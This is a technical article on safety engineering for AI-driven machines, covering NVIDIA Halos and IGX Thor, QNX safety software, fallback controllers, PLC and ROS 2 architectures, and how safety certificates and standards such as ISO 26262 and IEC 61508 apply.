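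Discarding reports from an untrusted camera can also remove a warning. NVIDIA's announcement says the forklift's protection comes back on when image conditions become unreliable, but the *Deployment Guide* lists only one such fault, the failure of all safety-relevant cameras. If one lens fogs up, the other cameras therefore have to cover its whole field of view. A further monitor, still a preview, checks the perception software. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain that when this monitor reports a fault, the state machine stops acting on new reports and does not command a safe state. If the protection were already muted, a report of a person entering might not restore it. NVIDIA says this monitor must not be used to trigger a safe state and provides an option to leave it out.

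Running the state machine on the island protects only part of the chain. The cameras' reports reach the island through the main processor, and a relay program on that processor forwards the island's commands. The commands in the example carry a checksum and a sequence number but no cryptographic signature, so an attacker who controlled Linux could probably forge a command to mute the protection. NVIDIA offers a separate interface, Edge Safety Link, for protected connections to sensors and actuators.

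If the relay stops, the forklift's side has to detect that its messages have stopped. With the default setting, the example receiver reports a heartbeat fault after about 55 seconds. NVIDIA's sample commands extend this to roughly nine minutes, which NVIDIA recommends only for demonstrations. A person could walk into the trailer long before either timeout expires. The forklift should therefore restore its own protection unless it receives fresh permission at intervals of less than a second.

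### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA describes the trailer example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a testing and certification company. A safety concept explains the hazards and the measures meant to control them. The inspection is evidence that outside specialists examined this reasoning, but NVIDIA's announcement does not give their findings, any conditions they set or the software version they considered.

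Inspecting a concept does not certify the finished system, and it cannot establish how often the cameras miss people at a particular loading dock, which depends on the cameras' positions, the lighting and the workers' clothing. The state machine may also change, because NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves each site's decision logic to the company that installs the system.

Version 1.3 of the software is an early-access release, and NVIDIA warns that some features should not be used in production. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the example was designed and validated for a single forklift, because with several in the area the system might send a command to the wrong one. When the underlying platform launched in mid-2026, GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reported that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and Halos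 OS for certification readiness.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Simplex works well for the warehouse vehicle because it can usually stop safely where it is, but a car that stops in its lane on a motorway can cause a collision. Suppose the car's main driving network fails at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the fallback controller brakes gently at 2 m/s² while moving to the hard shoulder. The car needs 15 s and 225 m to stop, and the controller has to steer throughout.

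The fallback therefore has to track the lane and the other cars. It could follow a path the main system stored before failing, but a one-degree heading error would put the car 3.9 m off course after 225 m, more than the width of a typical lane. The fallback needs working sensors and some perception software of its own, which makes it much harder to verify than a program that only applies the brakes. If it shares its only camera with the main network, blinding that camera disables both.

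The switching condition also changes, so that the main system may continue only while there is a stopping place within reach and the fallback has the sensors to get there. If a long bridge has no shoulder, the car may have to slow down or avoid entering it in automated mode.

A walking humanoid robot has less time. In a common simplified model, its mass is concentrated at a fixed height h above the ground. The robot can come to rest without another step only if

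x + v × √(h/g)

lies within the area its foot covers, where x is how far the mass is ahead of the ankle, v is its forward speed and g is now gravitational acceleration. With h = 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.3 s. If the mass is directly above the ankle and the foot extends 0.12 m forward, the robot can stop on the spot only below 0.4 m/s. At 1 m/s it has to take at least one more step, and cutting its power would make it fall, possibly onto the person it was meant to protect.

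NVIDIA's preview application for Agility's humanoid robot Digit commands a slowdown when a person is within 2 m and an emergency stop within 1 m. By default, the integrator accepts reports up to one second old, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time. The person could reach the robot before the stop command arrives. After the command, the robot would still have to take a last step, for which its balance controller needs power, sensor data and processor time.

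## How cars, robots and factories combine these parts

Carmakers, robot makers and factory operators buy many of the same kernels, hypervisors and safety processors, but they arrange them differently because their machines reach safety in different ways. Suppliers' announcements mix products in use with products that no customer has yet built into a machine. A "design win" means that a manufacturer has chosen a part for a future model. "Production-ready" means that the supplier itself judges that a product could go into production, and "early access" means that developers can try an unfinished version.

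### Driving computers in cars

A car with driver assistance usually has a driving computer that runs neural networks and plans the car's path. It sends requests over the car's internal network to separate steering and brake control units, each with its own microcontroller. The brake unit also handles anti-lock braking and stability control, so the driver can still brake if the driving computer fails.

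The chipmaker Axera and QNX announced a small driving computer on 6 August 2026 that combines Axera's M57 chip with the QNX operating system. It mainly detects objects ahead of the car and helps avoid collisions. According to Gasgoo's *Axera Semiconductor and QNX Jointly Launch Intelligent Driving Platform* (2026), several Chinese carmakers had already chosen it, and mass production was due to begin later that year.

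Two weeks later, the driving-software company Momenta, the chipmaker XHEART and QNX announced a more ambitious platform. It runs Momenta's automated-driving software on XHEART's X7 chip, with QNX OS for Safety as the operating system. Vimal (2026), in *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform*, says the aim is a ready-to-use package for carmakers. The partners call it production-ready but have not named a carmaker or a start date, so it is less far along than Axera's platform.

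Monika (2026), in *Momenta, XHEART, QNX partner on safety-certified physical AI driving platform*, writes that "the solution" has an ASIL D certificate. In a June 2026 brief, QNX claims that rating for its safety operating system and safety hypervisor, so the certificate probably covers the operating system and not Momenta's neural networks.

The partners want the platform to be usable in cars that comply with UN Regulation No. 171, which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. The driver is therefore the main fallback. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 2 s to take over travels 60 m first. The car must still hold its lane over that distance, but the announcement does not explain which processor would do this if the X7 chip failed.

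Qualcomm and Infineon agreed in November 2026 to develop a microcontroller subsystem for Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride driving computers (Vimal, 2026, *Infineon, Qualcomm sign agreement for central vehicle computers*). Such a microcontroller could supervise the main chip from outside, like the one on NVIDIA's IGX Thor boards.

Tesla runs its driver-assistance software on Linux. The driving computer it put into production in 2019 has two identical chips, each with its own memory and power supply. Both chips plan the car's next movement. An on-chip lockstep processor compares the plans and makes the final check before a command goes to the steering or brakes. This arrangement protects against a failed chip or power supply, but it does not help if both chips run the same network on the same images and miss the same pedestrian.

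### Orders for future vehicles

Several other QNX projects have customers but no cars on the road yet. In *QNX, neueHCT smart camera selected by German automaker for China*, Vimal (2026) reports that an unnamed German carmaker has chosen a smart camera from the supplier neueHCT for a global passenger-car platform that will launch in China. QNX (2026) says that production will begin in 2027 and projects several million units within three years. This supplier forecast depends on how many cars the carmaker sells.

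Coretura, a joint venture of Daimler Truck and Volvo Group, signed an agreement in September 2026 to use Alloy Kore for trucks (BNN Bloomberg, *BlackBerry signs Alloy Kore software deal with Daimler-Volvo joint venture Coretura*, 2026). QNX developed Alloy Kore with the automotive software company Vector as a common base for many kinds of control units. Sia (2026) reports in *QNX Partners with ORITEK to Advance Next-Generation ADAS in China* that QNX has also adapted version 8.0 of its software to ORITEK chips. QNX says a forward-facing product already uses the combination.

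Carmakers buy these parts already combined partly to save work. In a QNX survey of 1,100 automotive software developers, respondents spent an average of 35% of their time integrating software below the application level. QNX sells software that is already integrated, so it has an interest in that result.

### What QNX's installed base counts

QNX (2025) announced that its software was in more than 275 million vehicles, 100 million more than in 2020. The research firm Counterpoint confirmed the figure from the number of QNX products shipped and the number of cars that contain them.

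QNX's vehicle total includes cars in which its software only plays music as well as cars in which it runs beside a neural network that can apply the brakes. The company sells software for instrument displays, hands-free calling, sound and driver assistance, and does not publish separate totals for these uses. AI-driven controllers could therefore make up a small or large fraction of the total.

The figure is also weak evidence for the reliability of QNX's current kernel. About 175 million of the cars had already been counted by 2020, years before QNX released version 8.0. Those cars ran earlier versions, which had a different scheduler and handled interrupts differently.

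QNX's backlog of expected royalties passed $1.2 billion in 2026, up from about $950 million at the end of its 2026 financial year. 第一财经's *QNX特许权使用费创历史新高，嵌入式软件为何重获关注？* (2026), a Chinese business report, explains that QNX adds royalties to the backlog when it wins a design and can estimate them. It books the revenue only after the customer starts production. Robots, industrial automation and medical devices contributed to the recent growth, but the backlog doesn't show how many of these machines are in use.

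### Robots on NVIDIA's IGX Thor

IGX Thor has 14 Arm processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Halos Core, its base software, is in early access both with and without the QNX virtual machine for safety functions. The Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects sensors and motors over Ethernet, using a protocol designed to detect corrupted or missing data.

IGX Thor's processor and built-in GPU share memory that can deliver 273 GB/s. A robot maker should therefore repeat Zhang and Ma's interference test on this hardware before putting a stop controller in the QNX virtual machine.

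Agility plans to use IGX Thor and Halos in the system that detects people near its humanoid robot Digit. The company is still developing that system. NVIDIA describes a two-stage approval process:

1. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory checks Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against attacks, and whether Agility has integrated the Halos parts correctly.
2. Agility takes the laboratory's report to an independent certification company, which assesses the complete system.

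The laboratory is an accredited inspection body, but it belongs to NVIDIA, whose products it inspects, so the independent evidence comes from the second stage. NVIDIA lists 43 member companies, 23 of them in robotics, including Boston Dynamics and the forklift maker KION. Member companies do not necessarily have robots running Halos.

QNX has a longer history in robots but gives few details. Its *Robotics Solution Guide* mentions autonomous forklifts and proton-therapy machines without naming a manufacturer. The guide also lists "adaptive time-partitioning" as a feature of version 8.0, which contradicts the reply on QNX's forum. A robot maker who needs reserved processor time for a group of threads should ask QNX whether version 8.0 provides it before choosing the system.

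### Connecting ROS 2 to a real-time layer

Many robot developers build their software on ROS 2, an open-source collection of libraries and tools. A ROS 2 program consists of nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. A camera node can publish images without specifying which nodes will read them, so developers can replace a detector without rewriting the rest of the program. ROS 2 usually runs on Linux, and a message may wait while the receiving node finishes other work.

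In the warehouse vehicle, ROS 2 could connect to the stop controller like this:

1. The detector node publishes the positions of people and obstacles.
2. A planning node reads them, chooses a speed and publishes it as a command.
3. A bridge program copies the newest command into a small shared buffer, with a sequence number and a timestamp.
4. Every 10 ms, the stop controller reads its own sensors and the buffer. It rejects a command that is too old or too fast, then sends a permitted speed to the motors.

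The stop controller never waits for a ROS 2 message, and it responds to a frozen planning node as it would to a Linux crash. The buffer holds only the newest command because a queue would make the vehicle carry out older commands first.

The ros2_control framework provides a standard version of the fast loop. On each pass, it reads the hardware, runs the controllers and writes their commands. The loop can run in a high-priority thread on PREEMPT_RT Linux, but a kernel fault can still disrupt it. micro-ROS moves nodes onto microcontrollers running an RTOS such as FreeRTOS or Zephyr, and a Linux program called the agent connects them to the other nodes. If Linux crashes, the agent stops too, but the microcontroller can keep running and stop the robot.

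ROS 2 lets developers set a deadline for messages on a topic. This setting only reports that a message is late, and the report may also arrive late on a busy computer. The stop controller therefore has to check the data's age with its own clock.

NVIDIA's plans for Halos include robotics middleware, the software layer to which ROS 2 belongs, but the company says the middleware is not yet for safety applications. Many mobile robots therefore keep the emergency stop outside this layer. Their stop button and safety-rated laser scanner connect to a separate safety controller that can cut power to the motors.

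### The scan cycle of a factory controller

Factories have used that separation for decades. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine by repeating a scan cycle:

1. It reads all its inputs, such as switches and sensors, and stores their values.
2. It runs the whole control program using the stored values.
3. It writes the results to its outputs, such as motors and valves.
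4. It handles communication and checks itself, then starts again.

Because the inputs stay fixed during step 2, every part of the program uses the same readings from the machine. But if a sensor changes just after step 1, the PLC doesn't read the change until the next scan and responds at the end of that scan, so the reaction can take almost two scans.

Suppose a conveyor moves at 0.5 m/s and its PLC has a 10 ms scan. The input filter adds 3 ms and the output relay adds 10 ms. The longest reaction time is about 2 × 10 + 3 + 10 = 33 ms, during which the conveyor moves 1.7 cm. If an engineer added a neural network to the control program and it took 25 ms to run, each scan would last 35 ms. The longest reaction time would rise to 83 ms, during which the conveyor would move 4.2 cm.

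The engineer can keep the neural network from delaying the scan by running it separately and letting the PLC read its latest result. If a scan exceeds the watchdog's time limit, the PLC typically stops the program and sets its outputs to values chosen in advance.

### The separate safety controller

The ordinary PLC runs the machine, and a safety controller protects people from it. The safety controller has its own program and usually two processing channels that check each other. Its sensors often have two contacts so the controller can detect when one fails. Its outputs must have power for the machine to run, so a cut cable stops the machine.

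For example, when a worker reaches through a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of a machine, the safety controller signals the motor drive to remove torque. The drive does so even if the PLC is still commanding the motor to turn. Messages between these devices can travel over the same network as ordinary data because both ends check a counter, a checksum and a time limit. If valid messages stop arriving, the drive removes torque by itself.

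Some manufacturers run the control and safety programs on one purpose-built controller that isolates them from each other. In chemical plants, the safety system commonly also has its own sensors and valves, so one stuck valve cannot disable both control and protection.

### Software controllers on shared computers

A software controller runs the PLC's scan cycle as a program on an industrial computer. Siemens, for example, sells a software version of its S7-1500 controller that keeps running while Windows restarts on the same machine. A factory can then use one computer for control, operator displays and camera inspection. Sharing the computer creates the same isolation problems as in the warehouse vehicle, including competition for caches and memory.

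When the PLC program moves onto a shared computer, the safety controller is still a separate box. Intel and QNX propose moving safety work onto the shared computer too. Their platform combines an Intel Atom x6427FE processor with QNX OS for Safety 8.0. Intel (2026) says the platform can run safety and non-safety software together and calls its hardware and software foundation "pre-certified". The processor includes VT-d, Intel's counterpart to an SMMU, and the platform supports secure boot.

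This could save a machine builder a separate controller and its wiring, but it makes the two kinds of software less independent. A failed power supply would stop both, so the outputs must still go to a safe state when power is lost. Intel's brief is a product advertisement with no named customers or response times, so it shows that the platform is for sale but not that any factory relies on it.

### What security agencies advise about AI in industrial control

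Security agencies use the term operational technology for computers that monitor or control physical equipment, from PLCs to the control rooms of power plants. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries jointly published voluntary advice on AI in these systems. The US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart co-wrote the main document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

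Its firmest statement is that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also warn that AI may be too slow for strict timing requirements and may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

The document does not ban AI from controllers, and it lists small predictive models on modern PLCs as an existing use, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and "maintaining a known safe state". Maintaining a safe state comes close to a safety function, and the agencies do not explain where the boundary lies. A cautious engineer could let such a model request a shutdown early but never delay or cancel one that the safety controller has ordered.

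For AI that actively controls equipment, CISA recommends a human in the loop, limits that define safe behaviour, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Suppose an AI system proposes new temperature settings for a chemical reactor. An operator approves each change, the PLC accepts only values between 70 and 85 °C, and a separate safety system shuts off the heating at 95 °C regardless of the PLC's commands. If the AI's predictions become too inaccurate, the plant returns to a fixed setting.

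Human approval works here because the temperature changes over minutes. Nobody can approve a brake command every 10 ms, so fast machines have to rely on automatic limits. The agencies warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them.

False alarms can also make the human check less reliable. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, a model that checks a pump once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks would produce about 43 false alarms a month. If the pump has one real fault a month, an operator who has learned to dismiss the alarms may dismiss that one too. Operators who depend on AI may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which weakens manual control as a fallback.

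To limit attacks, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. An attacker who takes over a maintenance predictor can then falsify its advice but cannot command a valve through it. Operators should also ask suppliers which devices contain AI, whether they need an internet connection, and how to switch the AI off.

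Newer advice covers AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The guidance is also meant for critical infrastructure. The directorate's introduction to it recommends introducing agents step by step, limiting them to low-risk tasks and keeping them under human oversight (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Safety functions are high-risk, so this advice would rule out using agents for them.

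### How the sectors differ

The values below are typical orders of magnitude, not limits from a standard.

| | Cars | Robots | Factories and process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | About 10 ms for brake and steering control, tens of milliseconds for perception | About 1 ms for an arm, 10 to 100 ms for a slow vehicle | 1 ms or less for coordinated motors, 10 to 100 ms for many machines, seconds for some chemical processes |
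| Safe state | Driver in control, or stopped away from traffic | Standing still, and balanced if it walks | Motors without torque and valves in set positions, though some processes still need cooling |
| Service life | 10 to 20 years | 5 to 15 years | 15 to 30 years |
| Updates | Often over the air, within vehicle-approval rules | By the maker or operator, often between shifts | Usually during planned shutdowns |

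A short deadline matters most when the safe state is hard to reach. An industrial arm has a 1 ms control loop, but its safety controller can remove torque and apply the brakes without that loop. A humanoid robot, however, cannot reach a safe state without its balance loop. A chemical process may allow minutes for a decision but need its pumps running for hours afterwards, so cutting all power could be the wrong response.

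Long service lives make AI harder to maintain. A plant may keep a controller for 20 years, while the maker of an AI accelerator may stop updating its driver much sooner. CISA warns that models can become less accurate when a production process changes, so the operator may also need to retrain the model several times during a safety controller's life.

Isolation helps here because it lets the operator replace the network without changing the safety program. The warehouse's owner could install a better detector every few months and leave the stop controller unchanged for years. But a new detector may read twice as much data from memory for each image and slow the stop controller on the next core. The owner would therefore have to repeat the timing tests after each detector update, even though the safety software was the same.

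## What safety certificates cover

The maker of the warehouse vehicle can buy an operating system that already has a safety certificate, even though it was not developed for that vehicle. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The certificate applies under conditions set by the operating system's developers, and the maker has to show that the vehicle meets them.

### How an assessor certifies a kernel without a machine

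The work typically takes six steps:

1. The developers assume what customers will need. One assumed requirement might be that no process can write to another's memory without permission, to ASIL D.
2. They follow a documented process in which a reviewer can trace every requirement to the design, the code and the tests.
3. They analyse hazards by working out what could happen if each kernel function failed. A timer might fire late, for example, or a message might arrive twice.
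4. They test the kernel and measure how much of its code the tests exercised.
5. They qualify their tools, because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a wrong program.
6. They write a safety manual with the conditions that a buyer must meet.

An assessor then examines the records and issues the certificate. In its 2025 brief, QNX says the restrictions in its safety manuals come from hazard analyses of the operating system's components. QNX's methods include formal verification and static analysis, which searches code for errors without running it.

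For the highest safety levels, developers commonly use a strict measure of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the kernel switches to a thread only if that thread is ready, outranks the running one and may use this core. Two tests are enough to produce both a switch and no switch, but modified condition/decision coverage requires four. All three conditions hold in one test, and a different single condition fails in each of the other three. Even full coverage cannot reveal a condition that the programmer forgot, because the missing check leaves no code to measure. Developers therefore derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed.

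In its *Certificate* (2015) for an earlier version of QNX OS for Safety, TÜV Rheinland accepted the system for safety goals up to ASIL D and applications up to SIL 3. Its exact rating under IEC 61508 was SC 3 (systematic capability 3), which means that the developers took the precautions against design faults that SIL 3 requires. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, including its sensors, processor and brakes, so "a SIL 3 operating system" is shorthand for one that a SIL 3 function may use.

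TÜV Rheinland also limited the certificate to products identical to the one tested and set it to expire after five years, or sooner if the underlying standards changed. QNX and the test institute kept a separate list of approved versions. If QNX's current certificates have the same terms, the company may have to renew them when the new edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, is published.

### How one change breaks the safety argument

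Suppose the safety manual requires every device that can write directly to memory to be behind an SMMU. The warehouse vehicle meets this condition at first, but a year later the maker switches to a cheaper Wi-Fi card that bypasses the SMMU on this board.

The kernel has not changed by a single byte, and its certificate is still valid. But the maker's safety argument went like this:

- The stop controller brakes in time if its speed value is correct.
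- The speed value stays correct because no other component can overwrite it.
- No other component can overwrite it because the kernel restricts programs and the SMMU restricts devices.

The Wi-Fi card is now an unrestricted device, so a bug in its firmware could change the speed value. The argument fails even if the card passes every test. The maker has to put the card behind the SMMU or find other evidence that a stray write cannot cause harm.

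The certificate also leaves out software that the maker adds. QNX lists the microkernel, the process manager, a C library and the SMMU service as parts of QNX OS for Safety, but no driver for a motor, camera or GPU. The maker therefore has to develop the motor driver to the required level or show that another part of the vehicle makes the driver's faults harmless.

Parts of the same package can have different ratings. In August 2025, QNX rated its C++ library ASIL D but was still waiting for the IEC 61508 certificate. It rated the C++17 headers and templates only ASIL B and SIL 1. If the vehicle's stop function needed SIL 2, a maker who used those templates in the stop controller would need extra evidence for them.

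### Certificates for QNX and NVIDIA software

The table gives the levels that the vendors report. QNX's website links to certificates for both of its products. IEC 62304 covers medical software, and Class C is its strictest class. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for vehicles.

| Product | Hardware | Standard and level | Assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNX OS for Safety 8.0 | Not tied to one chip, according to QNX | ISO 26262 ASIL D, IEC 61508 SIL 3, IEC 62304 Class C, ISO/SAE 21434 | TÜV Rheinland | Certified |
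| QNX Hypervisor for Safety 8.0 | 64-bit Arm and x86 processors | ISO 26262 ASIL D, IEC 61508 SIL 3, IEC 62304 Class C | TÜV Rheinland, which QNX names without giving a hypervisor version | Certified |
| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0 | Orin, judging by the version number | ISO 26262 ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Certified |
| NVIDIA Halos Core for cars | Probably Thor | ISO 26262 ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | "Certified" or "inspected", depending on the announcement |
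| NVIDIA Halos Core for robots | IGX Thor | No certified level announced | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection under way in June 2026 |

Reports that the QNX hypervisor has SIL 4 trace back to an announcement on 10 March 2026, in which QNX (2026) said the hypervisor was "engineered to meet" requirements including IEC 61508 SIL 4. In a brief from the same month, however, QNX described it as pre-certified to SIL 3. QNX's website also lists SIL 3 and has no entry for IEC 61508 SIL 4, and its *Products & Updates* gives SIL 3 for versions 2.0 and 2.2. Buyers should therefore assume SIL 3.

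The higher number, SIL 4, may come from the railway industry. QNX lists that rating for its safety operating system on an older product page, under the rail standards EN 50128 and EN 50657. The rating does not apply to the hypervisor or to IEC 61508.

### Does NVIDIA's certificate cover Thor?

In January 2025, NVIDIA reported that TÜV SÜD said DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D, "pending final certification activities". By May, NVIDIA (2025) was describing the system as certified. Neither announcement names a chip, but NVIDIA's DriveOS 6 releases run on Orin, while Thor uses version 7, so the certificate for 6.0 is evidence about Orin.

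NVIDIA's wording about Thor varies. NVIDIA says on a page about its developer kit that the chip "supports up to" ASIL D uses, and on another page calls the kit's DriveOS "safety certifiable", which means it could be certified. In June 2026, NVIDIA called Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, "certified to automotive safety standards" and compliant with ASIL D. But in a press release that month, NVIDIA (2026) mentioned only TÜV SÜD's "inspection" of the Thor chip and Halos Core. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported the same news as a "certification" of Halos Core.

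Public evidence indicates that DriveOS on Orin has an ASIL D certificate and that TÜV SÜD has carried out an inspection for Thor. Halos Core may also have a certificate, but a buyer should ask to see it and check which chip and software version it covers. Robot makers need further evidence in any case, because ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles.

A chip can also have separate ratings for design faults and random hardware faults. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* reports ASIL D for Orin's protection against design faults and ASIL B for its protection against random hardware faults. Under ISO 26262, the usual target for ASIL B is that at least 90% of the random fault rate in safety-related hardware is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, and for ASIL D it is 99%. If that hardware has 1,000 random faults per billion hours, up to 100 can be harmful and uncovered under ASIL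 B, and up to 10 under ASIL D. An advertisement that gives only "ASIL D" may therefore refer only to the chip's rating for design faults.

QNX's certificates leave a similar gap for machine builders. QNX describes its products as "certifiable" rather than certified under ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, two standards for safety-related controls on machinery. The warehouse vehicle's maker could use the IEC 61508 certificate as supporting evidence but would still have to assess the complete stop function.

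### The route to safety-rated Linux

Linux is hard to certify by conventional methods because its developers did not start from safety requirements or a formal design. In slides from December 2025, NVIDIA estimates that qualifying the kernel this way would take 1,226 engineers one year and cost about $300 million. A typical product uses 5 to 10% of the roughly 36.8 million lines of code in version 6.5. The estimate assumes 5%, or about 1.8 million lines, and that one engineer can qualify 1,500 lines a year. The result would apply to only one version of the kernel, which receives about 78,000 changes a year.

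To reduce this work, some companies qualify only a small part of Linux. Others don't qualify Linux at all and rely on an external monitor, as the warehouse vehicle does. A few analyse one complete product, but they have to repeat much of the analysis for the next one.

NVIDIA proposes to qualify the parts of Linux that a safety task needs and to protect them from the rest of the kernel. In NVIDIA's design:

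1. The kernel creates a separate pool of memory for each safety level at startup.
2. The MMU allows code to write only to memory at its own level or a lower one.
3. When a thread enters a safety-related function in a driver, the kernel switches the thread to that function's level. It switches back when the function ends.
4. After startup, the kernel refuses requests for more safety-rated memory.

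In ordinary Linux, an unqualified camera driver could overwrite the data of an ASIL B program, but here the MMU blocks the write. Most existing drivers need no changes. However, the extra pools use more memory and the switches take processor time, and NVIDIA does not say how much.

Kernel code can also delay a program by corrupting the scheduler's data or switching off interrupts. NVIDIA therefore adds independent watchdogs. Some use challenge and response, in which the watchdog sends a value and the program must return the correct answer in time, so a program stuck in a loop cannot pass by repeating an old answer. This Linux would still be poorly suited to a 10 ms stop controller, because watchdogs cannot prevent a delay.

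NVIDIA is aiming to certify Linux to ASIL B under ISO 26262 and SIL 2 under IEC 61508. It plans to use ISO/PAS 8926, a specification for existing software that was not developed to ISO 26262. TÜV SÜD reviewed the plan and found that the approach could "in principle" meet ASIL B. However, it could not check a key analysis, meant to show that the monitors cover all the relevant failures, because NVIDIA had not done it yet. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA did not have a certified Linux.

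NVIDIA has also joined ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, and hopes to reach ASIL D and SIL 3 eventually. Red Hat is seeking certification for its in-vehicle Linux and has announced a "key milestone" towards it. If either company succeeds, the warehouse vehicle could run some safety checks under Linux. The detector would still need separate evidence, because a rating for the kernel does not cover a neural network running on it.

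### Evidence about the neural network itself

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive requirements for the neural network from the risks of the whole vehicle. They specify the training and test data, analyse how the network could fail, test it, and monitor it after release. They combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

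A usable requirement for a pedestrian detector might be that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 m on unlit roads. "Recognises people reliably" would be too vague. The test data would have to include enough people in dark clothing, in rain and partly hidden behind parked cars. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Twenty consecutive images of the same person would not count as 20 encounters, because whatever hides the person in one image probably hides them in the next.

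ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI and functional safety in all industries. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Developers can apply existing safety standards in full.
- Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify the properties the component needs and show by other means that it has them.
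- No known methods provide enough evidence.

An image detector would usually fall into the middle class. The report also accounts for how the component connects to the safety function. In NVIDIA's trailer example, the network is part of the safety function because it helps decide when to mute the forklift's protection. The warehouse vehicle's detector is outside the stop function but can affect it indirectly, since a worse detector makes the stop controller intervene more often. Better isolation therefore reduces the evidence developers need about the network, but they may still need some.

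ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. It is probably the companion specification that the draft of IEC 61508 relies on for the middle class. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which leads the committee work on it, still called it "upcoming". Until it is published, robot makers have no counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800 that covers industrial machines in general.

Assessments under these standards can also take place long before test results are available. According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety planning for NVIDIA's Level 4 driving system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The system is meant to drive without human supervision in defined conditions. Like the inspection of the trailer example, this assessment covered a plan rather than a finished system.

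### What vehicle and machinery law requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, a carmaker needs approval before selling a new type of car. These regulations include No. 13-H for braking, No. 79 for steering, No. 152 for automatic emergency braking, No. 155 for cybersecurity, No. 157 for automated lane keeping and No. 171 for driver assistance.

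Carmakers must explain the safety concept of electronic systems that brake or steer to the approval authority or a testing organisation it appoints, which checks the documents and tests the vehicle. Evidence under ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 8800 can support the application, but a certificate for the operating system cannot replace the application. For example, TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's driver-assistance system against UN requirements for complex electronics, but it examined only the parts that do not depend on a particular carmaker. The United States has no comparable approval before sale, and carmakers there certify their own compliance with federal standards.

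EU Regulation 2023/1230 applies to machines from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a detector whose weights stay fixed after training. The warehouse vehicle's maker has a good reason to give the stop controller its own laser scanner, because the detector is then less likely to count as a safety component.

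### The value of a certificate

Certification lets outside specialists examine source code, test records and design documents that a vendor would not show to the public. A robot maker could hardly repeat this review for each kernel it considers. The process also produces a written list of conditions for the maker to check. The vendor's duties continue after the certificate is issued. QNX, for example, gives customers lists of defects that might affect the safe behaviour of its safety products.

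Critics object that the public cannot see most of the evidence. TÜV Rheinland's 2015 certificate gives the number of the report behind it but none of the findings. NVIDIA's safety guidance is also confidential. Customers can negotiate access, but an injured worker or an independent researcher usually cannot. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may hinder attackers, but assessors could still publish a summary of the tests, exceptions and open problems.

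A more fundamental objection is that software certificates rely mainly on evidence about how developers worked rather than data on how often the product fails. The defence is that failure data is hard to collect. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, assuming a constant rate. SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, so demonstrating it this way would take about 30 million failure-free hours. One vehicle running continuously would need more than 3,400 years, and a significant software change could invalidate the hours already recorded.

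The defence is weaker for a kernel that runs in millions of cars. One million cars driven for 300 hours a year would accumulate 300 million hours, ten times the required amount. To use those hours as evidence, the vendor would need reliable reports of every dangerous kernel failure, sorted by version and use. QNX's figure of 275 million vehicles is a count of installations, not failures. A buyer has reason to ask for both failure data and good development records, because they are evidence of different things.

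### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the US board that accredits inspection bodies, classes the NVIDIA laboratory due to inspect Agility's humanoid robot as "Type C (second party)". A Type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies the items it inspects, as long as it keeps inspection separate from that work. An independent third party would be Type A.

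The accreditation for NVIDIA's laboratory lists "review of documentation" as the method in every field. For robots, the laboratory compares a product's documents with NVIDIA's application note for IGX, which draws on IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and other standards. When NVIDIA launched the laboratory, it expected to add testing later. The accreditation runs until 2 January 2027.

If the warehouse vehicle's maker submitted its design, the laboratory could notice that the new Wi-Fi card breaks a condition in NVIDIA's guidance. But if NVIDIA had forgotten to include that condition, comparing the design with the guidance would not reveal the problem. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, because a failed inspection could delay a product that uses its chips. It also helps write the standards, since it leads committee work on IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440.

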